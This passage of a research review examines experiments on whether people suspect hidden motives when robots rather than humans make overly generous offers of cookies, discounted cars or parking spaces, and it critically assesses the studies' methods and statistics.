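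This problem mainly affects the comparison between the robot and the man, and matters less for the comparison between the robot's offers with and without money. Passers-by could walk on as soon as the robot greeted them, before it mentioned any payment, so the people who heard about the two dollars were probably similar to those who didn't, unless the sight of the coin put some off. The fall from 61% to 30% is therefore good evidence that unexplained money can make people refuse a robot's offer, but much weaker evidence that people are as suspicious of robots as of humans.

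Twenty-one people took cookies from the robot without waiting for an offer, although nobody stole a coin. They can't have been very worried about poison. They may have been less cautious than other students, but their behaviour also fits the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation. People who take a cookie without being offered one have no generosity to explain, whereas the same cookie may seem more dangerous if the robot seems eager for them to eat it.

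The comparison between the online and in-person parts was meant to test whether the robot's physical presence mattered, but the participants also differed in country and age, and the online group made an imaginary choice while the in-person group made a real one. When the offer was a cookie alone, 26% of participants accepted it from the man online and 65% did in person, while the rates for the robot were 53% and 61%. Lebrun and colleagues propose that a photograph lacks the gaze and posture that people expect from a human but expect less from a robot.

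The researchers also mention a more ordinary possibility, that a fellow student in a university building seems safer than an unknown man met on a walk. Participants' written explanations support this. About 54% of the people considering the man's offer on screen said they didn't take food from strangers, compared with about 5% of those who met him on campus. The researchers add that New Zealanders tend to trust each other more than Americans do. These differences would not necessarily change how people saw the robot, which was equally unfamiliar in both countries.

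### A replication in which the money did not backfire

The 2024 study was also limited because it relied mainly on people's own explanations to measure suspicion and included no rating of the risk of eating the cookie. In their later paper on car sales, Lebrun and colleagues acknowledge that it focused on suspicion of the offer, not on whether people thought the man or the robot had ulterior motives. The team therefore ran a replication, published in 2025, with photographs of a man and a Nao and the same story about leftovers. They measured suspicion of the agent separately from suspicion of the offer.

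According to Lebrun and colleagues' summary in their parking study, people were again more suspicious when a human made the offer than when a robot did. More suspicious people were less likely to accept, while those who saw more benefit in the offer were more likely to. As in the first study, some participants were suspicious of a person who might be controlling the robot remotely. But Lebrun and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on plausible explanations that adding two dollars did not lower acceptance.

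This result is compatible with the model, in which the value of the money can offset the extra worry. But it weakens the claim that money reliably backfires when people only imagine a robot's offer. The evidence for that effect was already borderline in the 2024 study, so it isn't very surprising that another sample failed to show it. The larger falls on the New Zealand campus came from real choices about real cookies, and an online replication can't test whether those falls would happen again.

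The car-sales paper also reports that trust mediated people's choices in the replication, meaning that it statistically accounted for at least part of the link between what they suspected and whether they accepted. Suspicion may make people trust the agent less and therefore refuse, but people who already distrust robots might also be quicker to suspect a motive. A mediation analysis of answers given in one sitting can't establish whether the suspicion or the distrust came first.

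In their paper on plausible explanations, Lebrun and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the two studies disagreed. People may be more suspicious when they don't believe an explanation, and a robot that claims to have been eating cookies with friends is hard to believe. But the robot told the same story in both studies, so this could explain the different results only if the second group of participants found the story more believable than the first group did, and neither study measured this. The suggestion does point to a problem with the cookie experiments, which is that the researchers gave the man and the robot identical words to make the comparison fair, even though the words made sense only when the man said them.

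### An excuse that only a human can give

The man's story about leftovers was plausible but insufficient, because it didn't account for the two dollars. If Nao claimed to be a lonely millionaire who enjoyed giving money to students, that would explain the two dollars, but nobody would believe it. If a robot said a bakery was paying people to taste a new recipe, its explanation would be both sufficient and plausible. In *Plausibility of a Robot's Explanation Shapes Phantom Costs*, a poster about the work, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch recommend that robots give explanations that are both sufficient and plausible.

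To measure plausibility, Lebrun and colleagues repeated the online cookie scenario with 292 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. Participants decided whether to eat the cookie, explained why, and rated the agent's intentions. They then rated how strongly they agreed that a person, or a robot, might plausibly have just eaten cookies with friends. Agreement averaged 5.45 out of 7 for the person and 2.75 for the robot, though some participants found the robot's story believable and a few found the person's implausible.

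Adding money made no detectable difference to these ratings. But when Lebrun and colleagues asked online participants in 2024 whether the man or robot had given a good explanation for offering the cookie, adding two dollars lowered the man's rating from 4.64 to 2.53 and the robot's from 4.19 to 3.42. Together, the studies support distinguishing whether people believe a reason, which depends mostly on who gives it, from whether they find it good enough, which depends on how much the agent is offering.

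In the 2024 ratings, when the offer included money, people thought the robot had given a better explanation than the man, even though the words were the same and made less sense from a robot. People may have assumed that robots are there to give things to humans, which would explain the offer whatever the robot said about its friends. This would fit the version of the low self-interest account in which people are surprised by a robot's generosity but explain it by the fact that it is a robot. Or they may have expected less from a robot's explanation and so rated it more leniently.

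In the 2026 study, people who found the story less plausible were more suspicious of the agent, trusted it less and were less likely to eat the cookie. The size of this link is uncertain for the robot. Lebrun and colleagues report that each extra point of plausibility made people 7.68 times more likely to accept, but their model also allows the effect to differ between the man and the robot. If the baseline is the man offering only a cookie, as in the 2024 model, the 7.68 figure applies to him, and the odds of accepting the robot's offer would rise by a factor of only about 1.5 per point.

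The paper also describes plausibility as having a stronger effect on suspicion of the robot than of the man, which is hard to reconcile with its coefficients. On the same reading, they imply that a one-point increase in plausibility went with a fall of 0.75 points in suspicion of the man when he offered only a cookie, but 0.28 points for the robot. The researchers advise caution about the human results because some people who found the man's story implausible may have been thinking that it was a strange way to introduce an offer.

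A more basic limitation is that the researchers measured the story's plausibility but did not vary it. Everyone heard the same story, and some people found it more believable than others. Those people may also have liked robots more or been more trusting, and either could have made them less suspicious even if the story had no effect. Participants also rated the agent's intentions before they rated the story, so someone who had already decided that the robot had a hidden motive could have dismissed its story for that reason.

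Lebrun and colleagues predicted that an implausible story would damage moral trust, meaning trust in the agent's honesty and goodwill, more than trust in its competence. We would expect this if the story makes people suspect a hidden motive. But plausibility was about equally related to both kinds of trust. Lebrun and colleagues suggest that the questions may have overlapped, since "reliable" can describe a person's character as well as a machine's performance. We would also see this result if some people simply had a better opinion of the agent and rated everything about it more highly.

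To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign the robot's explanation at random, as Lebrun and colleagues recommend in more general terms. For example, some robots could talk about friends and others about a bakery. The robot and the offer would stay the same, so a difference in suspicion could be attributed to the explanation. Even then, the bakery would give participants both a more believable reason for the offer and a principal for whom the robot might be acting.

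If an implausible story does make people suspicious, the cookie experiments were biased against the robot. Most people didn't believe its excuse, yet online participants suspected it less than they suspected the man. They might have suspected it even less if the excuse had been believable. Alternatively, some people may have found a way to make sense of the robot's excuse. Lebrun and colleagues cite research in which participants who noticed a mismatch between what a robot said and what it looked able to do inferred that it had abilities it wasn't showing. Someone who reasons this way can accept that Nao has friends and eats cookies, and doesn't need to look for another motive.

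## Whether buyers suspect the robot, its manager or the product

The ratings in the cookie study covered only the robot's own reasons, so they couldn't show how many people suspected a human behind it. Lebrun and colleagues, in their 2025 experiment on car sales, asked separately about the seller, the seller's manager and the car. They also varied whether the seller or the manager set the price. Who sets it should matter a good deal if people see a robot as its owner's tool.

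### A $30,000 car for $5,000

The 855 participants, all Americans taking part online, imagined buying a used car at a dealership. A salesman called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, whose picture resembled Nao, showed them a car in apparently good condition. They read that such a car typically sells for $30,000. The seller gave the list price as $31,500 but offered "a special deal" of either $29,900 (about 5% off) or $5,000 (about 85% off), without explaining the discount.

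Half the participants read about a supervised seller, who had limited competence and had to negotiate the price with Steve, the manager. The other half read about an independent seller, who was highly competent, had sold more cars than anyone else at the dealership and set prices without consulting Steve. The descriptions gave Tim and Salesbot the same freedom, so the comparison between them is fair. But the independent seller was also more skilled than the supervised one, and buyers might be warier for that reason alone.

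Participants first decided whether to buy the car, then rated several statements from 1 to 7. Three were that the car was of high quality, that buying it would be risky and that it might have something wrong with it. Another was that the seller "has a hidden agenda in discounting the car", and another was that the manager did. Afterward, participants rated how autonomous the seller seemed and how much self-interest motivated the seller.

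### Whom people suspected

People thought Tim was much more self-interested than Salesbot, rating him 5.28 and the robot 2.77. They also saw him as somewhat more autonomous (4.92 against 4.34), although the two were described in the same way.

The table shows how many points suspicion of each target rose when the discount went from 5% to 85%, and how much higher it was when the seller was Tim rather than Salesbot.

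| Target of suspicion | Rise with Tim | Rise with Salesbot | Tim minus Salesbot, 5% off | Tim minus Salesbot, 85% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.53 | 0.88 | -0.12 | 0.53 |
| Seller | 1.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Manager | 1.10 | 0.51 | -0.13 | 0.46 |

The large discount made people more suspicious of all three targets, whoever was selling. People did suspect the robot of a hidden agenda, but the discount raised their suspicion of it less than half as much as their suspicion of Tim. The three gaps were statistically significant only at the large discount.

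The gap of 1.12 for the seller is almost the same as in Lebrun and colleagues' online cookie study, where people rated the man's "hidden reasons" 1.11 points higher than the robot's when the cookie came with two dollars. It is reassuring that two such different offers gave nearly the same result. The gap is also evidence against the social-actor account, which predicts that extra generosity makes people equally suspicious of the human and the robot. The persuasion knowledge model explains the gap little better, since both sellers obviously want to sell a car, although buyers may have assumed that only Tim would earn a commission.

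### Why suspicion did not simply move to the manager

Under the tool account, people who don't suspect the robot should suspect the person using it. They should therefore suspect Steve at least as much when he employs Salesbot as when he employs Tim. Lebrun and colleagues predicted equal suspicion. This was roughly true at the small discount, but at the large one, people suspected Steve 0.46 points less when the seller was a robot. Lebrun and colleagues nevertheless count their predictions about the manager as supported in the paper's discussion.

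Supervision also affected suspicion of the manager differently for the human and robot sellers. People suspected Steve 0.47 points more when he controlled Tim's prices than when Tim set his own. When he controlled Salesbot's prices, they suspected him only 0.08 points more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They suspected the robot's manager about as much as they suspected Tim's manager when Steve had no say in the price. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that people became more suspicious of the manager when the seller was following his rules, but their figures support this only for the human seller.

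This evidence against the tool account isn't conclusive. The fairest test compares how much people suspected Steve when he supervised Tim with how much they suspected him when he supervised Salesbot. They suspected him 0.36 points more with Tim, but this difference, averaged over both discounts, fell just short of statistical significance (p = .078). The evidence that supervision matters more for a human seller than for a robot is similarly borderline (p = .069).

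People were also less worried about the car when the robot was selling it, although the car and the price were the same. Some buyers may have taken Salesbot's $5,000 price for a mistake. That would fit all three results, because an error would explain the discount without a scheming robot, a scheming manager or a faulty car. Readers in Rao and colleagues' irony experiment treated an AI's odd remarks in much the same way, but Lebrun and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone thought the price was an error.

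People may also have formed a single impression of the dealership and rated everything accordingly. Answers to the five statements were strongly correlated, and Lebrun and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the seller and the manager as one entity. Someone who found the robot harmless or amusing could then also have been more relaxed about Steve and the car. On either explanation, less suspicion of the robot need not mean more suspicion of Steve or the car.

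### Why people still bought the car

Unlike the two dollars in the original cookie experiment, the large discount made people more willing to accept. It multiplied the odds of buying by 2.82 when Tim was selling and by 7.52 when Salesbot was. If half of people would buy the car from either seller at $29,900, these multipliers mean that 74% would buy it from Tim at $5,000 and 88% from Salesbot. In the actual results, the odds of buying at the large discount were 2.25 times as high with Salesbot as with Tim, while at the small discount there was no reliable difference.

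In the phantom cost model, people subtract the hidden costs they imagine from the benefit of an offer, which explains why suspicious people might still buy. If a car is worth $30,000, a price of $5,000 leaves the buyer $25,000 to cover whatever is wrong with it. She could expect a ruined engine and still think the car is a bargain. At $29,900, she saves only $100, so she can refuse without suspecting anything. The cookie offer included only two dollars to make up for the risk of poison.

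Lebrun and colleagues likewise suggest that a faulty car seems a less direct threat to health than a poisoned cookie, and that dealerships often provide warranties, which would limit the damage. The purchase was also hypothetical. Participants' incomes had no detectable effect on whether they bought, and the researchers say this is probably because nobody was spending real money. A person with $5,000 in savings might be more cautious at a real dealership.

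The discount therefore encouraged people to buy by making the car cheaper, but discouraged them by making them suspicious. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the discount's effect runs through suspicion. They multiply how much the discount raises suspicion by how much each extra point of suspicion changes the chance of buying among people offered the same discount. The result is the indirect effect. The direct effect is whatever the discount does in other ways, such as saving people money, and the two add up to the total effect.

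For Tim, the large discount raised the average of all five suspicion ratings by 1.40 points, and the indirect effect on buying was -0.22, or about -0.16 per point of suspicion. For Salesbot, suspicion rose by 0.74 points and the indirect effect was -0.10, or about -0.14 per point. Each point of suspicion thus seems to have put people off nearly as much when the seller was a robot. Salesbot's discount worked better partly because it aroused less suspicion.

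If the analysis coded buying as 1 and refusing as 0, as its standardised coefficients suggest, suspicion lowered Tim's sales by about 22 percentage points and Salesbot's by about 10. The direct effect of the low price was positive and larger, so sales rose overall.

These estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured difference between people affected both their suspicion and their buying, which the experiment can't check. Lebrun and colleagues randomly assigned the discount, so we can be fairly confident that it caused both the extra suspicion and the extra sales. But they couldn't randomly assign suspicion. People wary of used cars in general may have both suspected more and bought less, which would make the indirect effect look larger than it was.

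### Whether independence makes a seller more suspicious

People were more suspicious of the seller when it was independent, by about half a point judging from the published test statistics. Lebrun and colleagues report no sign that this difference was greater at the large discount than at the small one, so it may reflect a general wariness of independent salespeople. The paper's title, however, states that people perceive more phantom costs from autonomous agents when those agents make unreasonably generous offers. People were also slightly more worried about a heavily discounted car when an independent seller offered it, but the difference was only borderline (p = .063).

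On the combined measure, the total effect of independence was 0.10 points for Tim and 0.17 for Salesbot, and neither was statistically significant. This is partly because the measure averages five ratings, three of which concern the car, so it mostly reflects worries about the product. Averaging also cancels out opposite changes. When Tim set his own prices, people suspected him more and his manager less, much like the shift the tool account predicts for a robot.

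Independence had no detectable effect on whether people bought the car. This makes sense if buyers care more about whether the deal is bad than about whose idea it was.

### Whether self-interest explains the robot's advantage

Lebrun and colleagues also used mediation analysis to test whether independence and the discount affected suspicion by changing how self-interested the seller seemed. Independence made Tim seem 0.995 points more self-interested, and each extra point went with 0.216 points more suspicion. The product of the two, 0.215, is the indirect effect. Independence raised Salesbot's perceived self-interest almost as much, by 0.879 points, but each extra point went with only 0.075 points more suspicion. The indirect effect of 0.066 was only just statistically significant (p = .046).

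The large discount made Tim seem slightly less self-interested, which had a small negative indirect effect on suspicion (-0.073). It hardly changed how self-interested Salesbot seemed, and the indirect effect (-0.004) was not significant. The paper's discussion reverses the results for Salesbot. It describes self-interest as linking the discount to suspicion for both sellers, but independence to suspicion only for Tim. In the results, the link from independence was significant for both sellers, and the link from the discount was significant only for Tim.

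Tim's huge discount made people think he was less selfish, but it also made them more suspicious of his offer. Lebrun and colleagues suggest that the 5% offer looked selfish and manipulative because it brought the price only $100 below the usual value. Giving away $25,000 looks less greedy but is harder to explain. Seeming less selfish reduced suspicion slightly, but the discount's direct effect raised it by 1.473 points, about twenty times as much, so the extra suspicion must have come from something other than perceived selfishness.

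The paper's main explanation, that people suspect robots less because they see them as less self-interested, remains plausible and fits the pattern of results. People saw Tim as much more self-interested than Salesbot at both discounts, but suspected him reliably more only at the large one, as the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation predicts.

However, Lebrun and colleagues analysed the two sellers separately. People who thought Tim was more self-interested tended to be more suspicious, and the same was weakly true of Salesbot. These analyses don't test whether self-interest explains the difference in suspicion between Tim and Salesbot. The pattern would look the same if people were more likely to blame a strange price on an error when it came from a robot.

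The researchers propose a better test that would describe the seller as earning commission, trying to meet a sales quota or gaining nothing from the sale. Self-interest would be a much more convincing cause if buyers suspected a robot with a quota as much as a man with one, and suspected neither much when there was nothing to gain. The researchers would also need to give some buyers a good reason for the discount, since every buyer in this experiment had to guess the reason.

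Studies of other kinds of exchange suggest that people see machines as lacking selfish motives. *Machine talk*, by Chai, Li and Huang, compared compliments that customers received from service robots and from human staff. People were more receptive to flattery from robots, because they saw human flattery as self-serving. But they preferred sincere praise from humans, which they saw as kind, while they saw little motive in what robots said. If this applies to offers, people may neither suspect a robot of selfishness nor credit it with generosity, because they see little motive behind its offer.

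Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found a similar advantage for AI systems that enforce existing moral rules, for example by checking a supply chain for forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI systems more favourably than humans in this role and inferred fewer ulterior motives. The researchers argue that an AI system has no desire for wealth or status and can't enjoy the proceeds of a fraud. Participants in the cookie study who trusted Nao because it was a robot reasoned in a similar way, but a compliance officer isn't trying to sell anything.

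### Whom people see behind a machine

The question of who people think they are dealing with is older than sales robots. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked whether people who treat a computer socially are responding to its programmer. Everyone in their first study had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some people they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers. The two groups responded differently. If people normally had the programmer in mind, mentioning the programmers should have made no difference. A second study replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room and again found a difference.

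Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself as an independent source. If people tend not to think beyond the machine they are dealing with, this could help explain why Salesbot's manager attracted so little suspicion. But Sundar and Nass's participants had no particular reason to wonder who was behind the computer, whereas someone offered a $30,000 car for $5,000 does. Lebrun and colleagues' participants had also read about Steve by name and were asked directly about his motives, so they can't simply have forgotten him.

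More recent work suggests that people are more suspicious of a machine when they see it as speaking for the firm. Hwang, Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Something Smells Fishy*, report five experiments on sales assistants. When an assistant was obviously trying to persuade them, people found an AI's message more credible than a human's because they thought the AI was less likely to have hidden motives. But the difference shrank when the AI was associated with company-specific information, which made people think about the company's motives. *Can AI be suspicious?* (2022), a doctoral thesis on the same question, describes a customised AI as a proxy for the firm and reports that this also strengthened suspicion.

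These results support a narrower version of the tool account, in which people suspect the principal when something ties the machine closely to him. Steve's presence in the story may not have been enough, because only the description of supervision suggested that Salesbot spoke for him. In the thesis, the AI had an advantage only in highly suspicious sales situations, and people found the human more credible in less suspicious ones. The car experiment was partly similar, since Salesbot outsold Tim only when the discount was suspiciously large.

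People are more likely to look beyond a robot for someone to hold responsible when something has gone wrong. Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020), in *Robots or frontline employees?*, asked 331 Americans to imagine checking in at a hotel with a human receptionist or a Pepper robot. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants held the robot less responsible than the human for how the service went (3.47 against 4.01), and held the hotel slightly more responsible when it used the robot (4.35 against 4.12). Both differences were clearest after bad service.

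In a second study, 229 people read about a restaurant waiter who made mistakes. They blamed the restaurant more when the waiter was a robot that only repeated set tasks (3.99) than when it was a human (3.63). The score for a robot that could learn from experience was 3.84, which didn't differ reliably from either. *May robots be held responsible for service failure and recovery?* reports a compatible result from two experiments, in which people held the firm more responsible for a failure when the agent was less human-like.

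Responsibility seems to pass at least partly from the robot to the firm, but in the car experiment suspicion did not. A guest who has had a bad check-in knows that something went wrong, and since she can hardly blame a robot for being careless, she blames whoever installed it. But a buyer looking at a cheap car doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. To suspect the manager, she has to believe that he is hiding a plan, and a robot at the front desk may not make her think of one.

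An AI agent can make people more forgiving of a company that is hiding something. *Tackling tricky complaints* (Lan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied the vague promises that customer service agents give when a company has no plans to fix a problem. In one experiment, 212 people imagined that their posts had disappeared from a social media app. An AI or a human agent replied that the technical team would investigate and aim to fix the problem in the future. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the AI's motives as less bad than the human's (2.69 against 3.32), and they were more willing to forgive the company (5.54 against 4.80).

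The researchers asked about the agent's motives, not the company's, so we don't know whether people thought better of the company's intentions or only resented it less. The motives people attributed to the agent also explained little of the AI's 0.74-point advantage in forgiveness (the indirect effect was 0.13 points). But when the agents gave an excuse, blaming network problems beyond the company's control, people forgave the company more if the agent was human (4.58 against 3.77), and their ratings of the two agents' motives did not reliably differ.

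In another experiment by Lan and colleagues, people forgave the company less for a vague reply when they read that its AI could understand context and hold human-like conversations (3.22) than when they read that it could handle only basic conversations (4.17). They didn't rate the more capable AI's motives as any worse, so they don't seem to have suspected it more of stalling.

If people trust a robot more when it seems simple or harmless, Nao may have been an especially favourable choice for selling cars. Lebrun and colleagues point out in their parking study that earlier research on phantom costs had used no other robot. A different robot might have done worse. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) found in five experiments on robot salesclerks that people thought human-like robots less sincere when the robots were trying to persuade them.

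## Whether a more human-like robot is suspected more

People may have suspected the robots in the cookie and car experiments less than the men because the robots looked harmless, rather than because they were machines. Lebrun and colleagues tested the effect of appearance in their 2026 parking experiment. They predicted that people would hold a more human-like robot to human norms and look for a motive when it was too generous. If a machine-like robot did the same thing, people might think it had made an error.

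### Five robots and the man one of them copies

The researchers chose the robots from the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which has pictures of 251 robots and gives each a human-likeness score out of 100. Jibo, a tabletop device, scores 1.44. Sanbot scores 22.24, Nao 45.92 and Romeo, another humanoid, 62.22. Geminoid, an android that copies the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, scores 92.6. The human was Ishiguro himself, photographed in the same pose as the android.

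The 664 participants, all Americans, imagined looking for somewhere to park in an unfamiliar part of a city centre. One of the six agents called out to them, showed them a free space and asked whether they would like to park there. The agent also promised half of the participants $10 if they parked there, without saying why.

Participants decided whether to park and explained in their own words why the agent had made the offer. They then rated four statements about the agent's intentions and the parking spot, and these ratings make up the suspicion score, which runs from 1 to 7. After that, they rated the agent on 16 adjectives from a published scale of how human-like robots seem. The adjectives cover four dimensions: sociability, disturbance, intentionality and animacy (how alive something seems).

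### Whom people suspected

The $10 raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55. Across both offers, suspicion averaged 4.79 for the man and 4.08 for the android. The other four robots did not reliably differ from one another, and their combined average, calculated from the published averages, was about 3.5.

Suspicion rose only for the two agents that look like an adult man. It did not grow steadily with human-likeness, since people suspected Romeo no more than Jibo. Lebrun and colleagues report that people suspected the android more than each of the other four robots, but the smallest difference they give (0.29 standard deviations) does not pass their correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the android and at least one of these robots may therefore be due to chance.

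The researchers had predicted that human-likeness would affect suspicion when the offer was too generous. But the $10 raised suspicion by roughly a point and a half whichever agent offered it, with no significant difference between agents (p = .725). People suspected the man and the android more than the other robots both with and without the money. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes generous offers as increasing suspicion "especially for highly human-like agents".

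This looks like better evidence for the social-actor account than the cookie and car experiments, in which the extra generosity raised suspicion of the man more. However, only about 55 people saw each combination of agent and offer, so the difference between the money's effect on suspicion of the man and its effect on suspicion of any one robot has a margin of error of about two thirds of a point. In the 2024 cookie study, the money raised suspicion of the man by 0.63 points more than suspicion of Nao. The parking experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

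People also suspected the man more when he was only pointing out a free space, which the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation doesn't obviously predict. Many participants in the online cookie study refused food from the man because he was a stranger. Drivers may also be wary of a man they don't know who hails them in an unfamiliar area, even before he offers them anything. The android looks like the same man, so people may be wary of it too, whereas they are unlikely to fear that Jibo will rob them.

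The experiment also used only one human face, Ishiguro's. Participants found him as disturbing as his android and no more sociable. They might have been much less suspicious of another man or a woman, so the results can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of Ishiguro's appearance in that photograph.

### Why the human-likeness score predicted less suspicion

Suspicion was 0.72 points lower for each extra point on the overall human-likeness score, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is puzzling because people suspected the man most, and he is obviously the most human-like of the six.

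The puzzle comes from how the researchers calculated the human-likeness score. They averaged all 16 adjectives after reversing the four negative ones, so an agent counted as more human-like if people found it warm and trustworthy, and less so if they found it creepy. The android scored lowest, at 3.30, and the man's score did not reliably differ from that of Jibo, a tabletop device. The score therefore probably measures, in large part, how much people liked the agent, and it is not surprising that they were less suspicious of agents they liked.

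*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* distinguishes human-likeness, which is a property of the cues an agent gives, such as its face, from anthropomorphism, which is what an observer infers about the agent. The ABOT scores describe the robots' appearance, while the adjectives describe how people perceived the agent after hearing its offer.

The table compares the agents on each dimension and shows how the $10 changed the ratings. It also shows how suspicion changed with each extra point on a dimension, holding the other ratings and the offer constant.

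| Dimension | Adjectives | How the agents compared | Average without and with $10 | Change in suspicion per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | Warm, likeable, trustworthy, friendly | Man and android lowest | 4.13, 3.74 | -0.24 |
| Disturbance | Scary, creepy, weird, uncanny | Man and android highest | 3.08, 3.76 | +0.25 |
| Intentionality | Rational, self-reliant, intelligent, intentional | Man and android lower than Romeo | 4.44, 4.14 | -0.18 |
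| Animacy | Human-like, real, alive, natural | Man highest, then android | No reliable change | +0.05 |

The researchers assigned the offers at random, so the differences between the average ratings with and without money show that the offer itself changed how people saw the agents. These ratings may therefore be linked to suspicion partly because suspicion affected the ratings. Lebrun and colleagues recommend that future studies measure human-likeness before and after the offer.

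Animacy is the dimension closest to the everyday meaning of human-likeness. It is also the only one that the money didn't change, although the paper's discussion suggests that suspicious offers make agents seem more animate. People who saw an agent as more animate were only slightly more suspicious of it (p = .032). But this estimate holds creepiness and sociability constant, so it leaves out any suspicion that arises because looking human makes an agent seem creepier.

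### What people thought the robot was doing

One of the researchers sorted participants' explanations of the offer without knowing which agent or offer each participant had seen. He counted an explanation as mental if it referred to the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions, and as mechanical if it referred to the agent's design. Mechanical explanations included that the agent was programmed to make the offer, had malfunctioned or was doing its job. A second coder sorted about a quarter of the explanations and agreed with him almost perfectly.

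People were much more likely to give a mental explanation for the man than for any of the robots. When there was no money, the odds were at least 18 times as high. Only two people explained his offer mechanically. The number of mental explanations did not reliably differ between the robots, so people didn't explain the android's behaviour as they explained the man's, even though it looks almost exactly like him.

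When a robot added the $10, people gave more mental explanations and fewer mechanical ones. In Dennett's terms, they moved from the design stance towards the intentional stance. When the man added it, mental explanations may have become less common, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = .053).

People may take a machine's excessive generosity for a glitch, as some car buyers may have done with Salesbot's $5,000 price. If this were common, we might expect participants to give more mechanical explanations when the robot overpaid, but they gave fewer. However, this category also included the explanation that the robot was doing its job, which makes much more sense for a robot that points out free spaces than for one that pays people to use them. Mechanical explanations could therefore have become rarer even if more people suspected a malfunction. The researchers also asked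 participants to rate whether the offer was an error, which could have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

The paper concludes that people attribute more mind to an agent that is too generous. The explanations people gave support this for robots, but the money lowered the ratings of intentionality. Both results can be right, because two of the four adjectives used to rate intentionality were "rational" and "intelligent". Someone can believe that a robot wants her to park in a certain place and still think that paying her to do so is irrational.

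*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* found a small effect of appearance on the explanations people expect from robots. In the study, 180 people in the United Kingdom wrote how they would expect a domestic robot to explain everyday chores. The share of explanations that referred to mental states was 64% for a one-armed Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine, an android that looks like a woman. Most of the increase was between the first two robots, so human resemblance alone does not explain the trend.

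The same study found that people were less likely to expect a more human-like robot to say that its user had told it to do something. They were equally likely to expect a robot to mention its programming however human-like it looked. If a human-like robot seems less like someone's tool, people may also be less likely to suspect that someone is directing its offers. However, the study was exploratory, it did not correct for its many comparisons, and none of its participants received an offer.

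### How the money lowered acceptance

The $10 made people about 17 percentage points less likely to park in the spot. Lebrun and colleagues used mediation analysis to divide this effect in two, as they had done with the car discount. The money raised suspicion by 1.47 points, and each point of suspicion lowered the probability of accepting by 0.19, which gives an indirect effect of -0.28. When suspicion was held constant, the money raised the probability by 0.11:

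*total effect* = 0.11 − 0.28 = −0.17

Here, unlike at the car dealership, suspicion outweighed the attraction of the money. Ten dollars would not go far towards replacing a stolen car.

These figures combine all six agents, but the money must have reduced acceptance of the robots' offers as well as the man's. Only about one participant in six saw the man, so if the money had affected only his offers, his acceptance rate would have had to fall by more than 100 percentage points to produce an average fall of 17. The money backfire effect can therefore occur when people only imagine a robot's offer, although the 2025 replication of the cookie experiment did not find it.

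The estimate for suspicion is less secure than the total, because participants again rated their suspicions only after deciding.

Oddly, the money didn't make the offer seem more beneficial. People were no more likely to agree that it would be nice to have a parking spot and $10 than a parking spot alone. Lebrun and colleagues suggest that people may have been rating how much they liked the offer as a whole, or may already have discounted the money because of the phantom costs. If they had already discounted it, asking about benefits and suspicion separately doesn't cleanly separate the benefits from the phantom costs that the model subtracts from them.

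### People who imagined a remote operator

At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked everyone who had seen a robot whether they had thought a person was controlling it remotely. The published statistics imply that 111 people, about one in five, said they had. These people then rated the imagined operator's intentions. Their suspicion of the operator rose by 0.96 points for each extra point of suspicion in their main ratings of the robot and its offer.

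People who pictured an operator therefore seem to have suspected him about as much as the robot, rather than excusing the robot and blaming him. This result fits the tool account better than the car experiment, in which Lebrun and colleagues found that people suspected the manager less when his seller was a robot. A remote operator is more directly involved in the offer than a manager, since he would be speaking through the robot. But participants answered similar questions about the robot and the operator within a few minutes, so some may have repeated their answers.

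According to the paper's discussion, people were more likely to imagine an operator when a more human-like robot made the generous offer, but the results give this little support. The money increased the likelihood of imagining an operator more for Nao than for Jibo or Sanbot. The researchers found no such difference for Romeo or the android, although both look more human than Nao.

### Human-like looks in sales and games

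People seem to find a robot that is openly trying to sell something less sincere when it looks more human. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* attributes this to social presence, the sense of dealing with someone rather than something. On this view, the more a robot seems like a salesperson, the more customers use what they know about salespeople. This persuasion knowledge could make human-likeness matter in a shop even if it mattered little among most of the robots in the parking experiment.

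Some people connect human features with deception even when nobody is selling anything. In *Human-robot interaction*, a study of how robots' looks affect trust, researchers showed people one robot and then another with a face. Of the 37 people who trusted the first, 20 did not trust the second or were unsure about it. One participant preferred less human-like robots because human features made them "feel more deceptive". But just over half of those who had been unsure about the first robot trusted the one with a face.

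Robots that look almost human may do badly for a different reason, which is that they seem eerie. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more human-like, but like them less when the resemblance is close but imperfect. Bownds (2015) summarises a study by Mathur and Reichling that found this dip in how much people liked 80 real robot faces, and signs of it in an investment game. Their earlier work, which Wu (2016) describes, found higher expected wagers with mechanical robots than with humanoid ones.

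Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had 730 people play a trust game with bots whose pictures ranged from machine-like to human-like. Whatever a player sent to the bot tripled in value, and the bot decided how much to return, so sending money meant trusting the bot to reciprocate. People tended to send more to bots that looked more human, though the amount dropped for one eerie image.

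The uncanny valley alone can't explain the parking results. It predicts that people will trust a real human more than a near-human robot, but people suspected the man more than his android copy. They may have found the android eerie, but they also had a reason unrelated to eeriness to be wary of the man.

Appearance may matter mainly when people know nothing else about an agent. In a further experiment with 150 people, Oudah and colleagues told players whether the bot could plan its actions and exercise self-control. Players sent more money to bots with these abilities, and which of two pictures they saw no longer made a detectable difference. Participants in the parking experiment got no such description, so they had to judge the agent by its picture and its offer.

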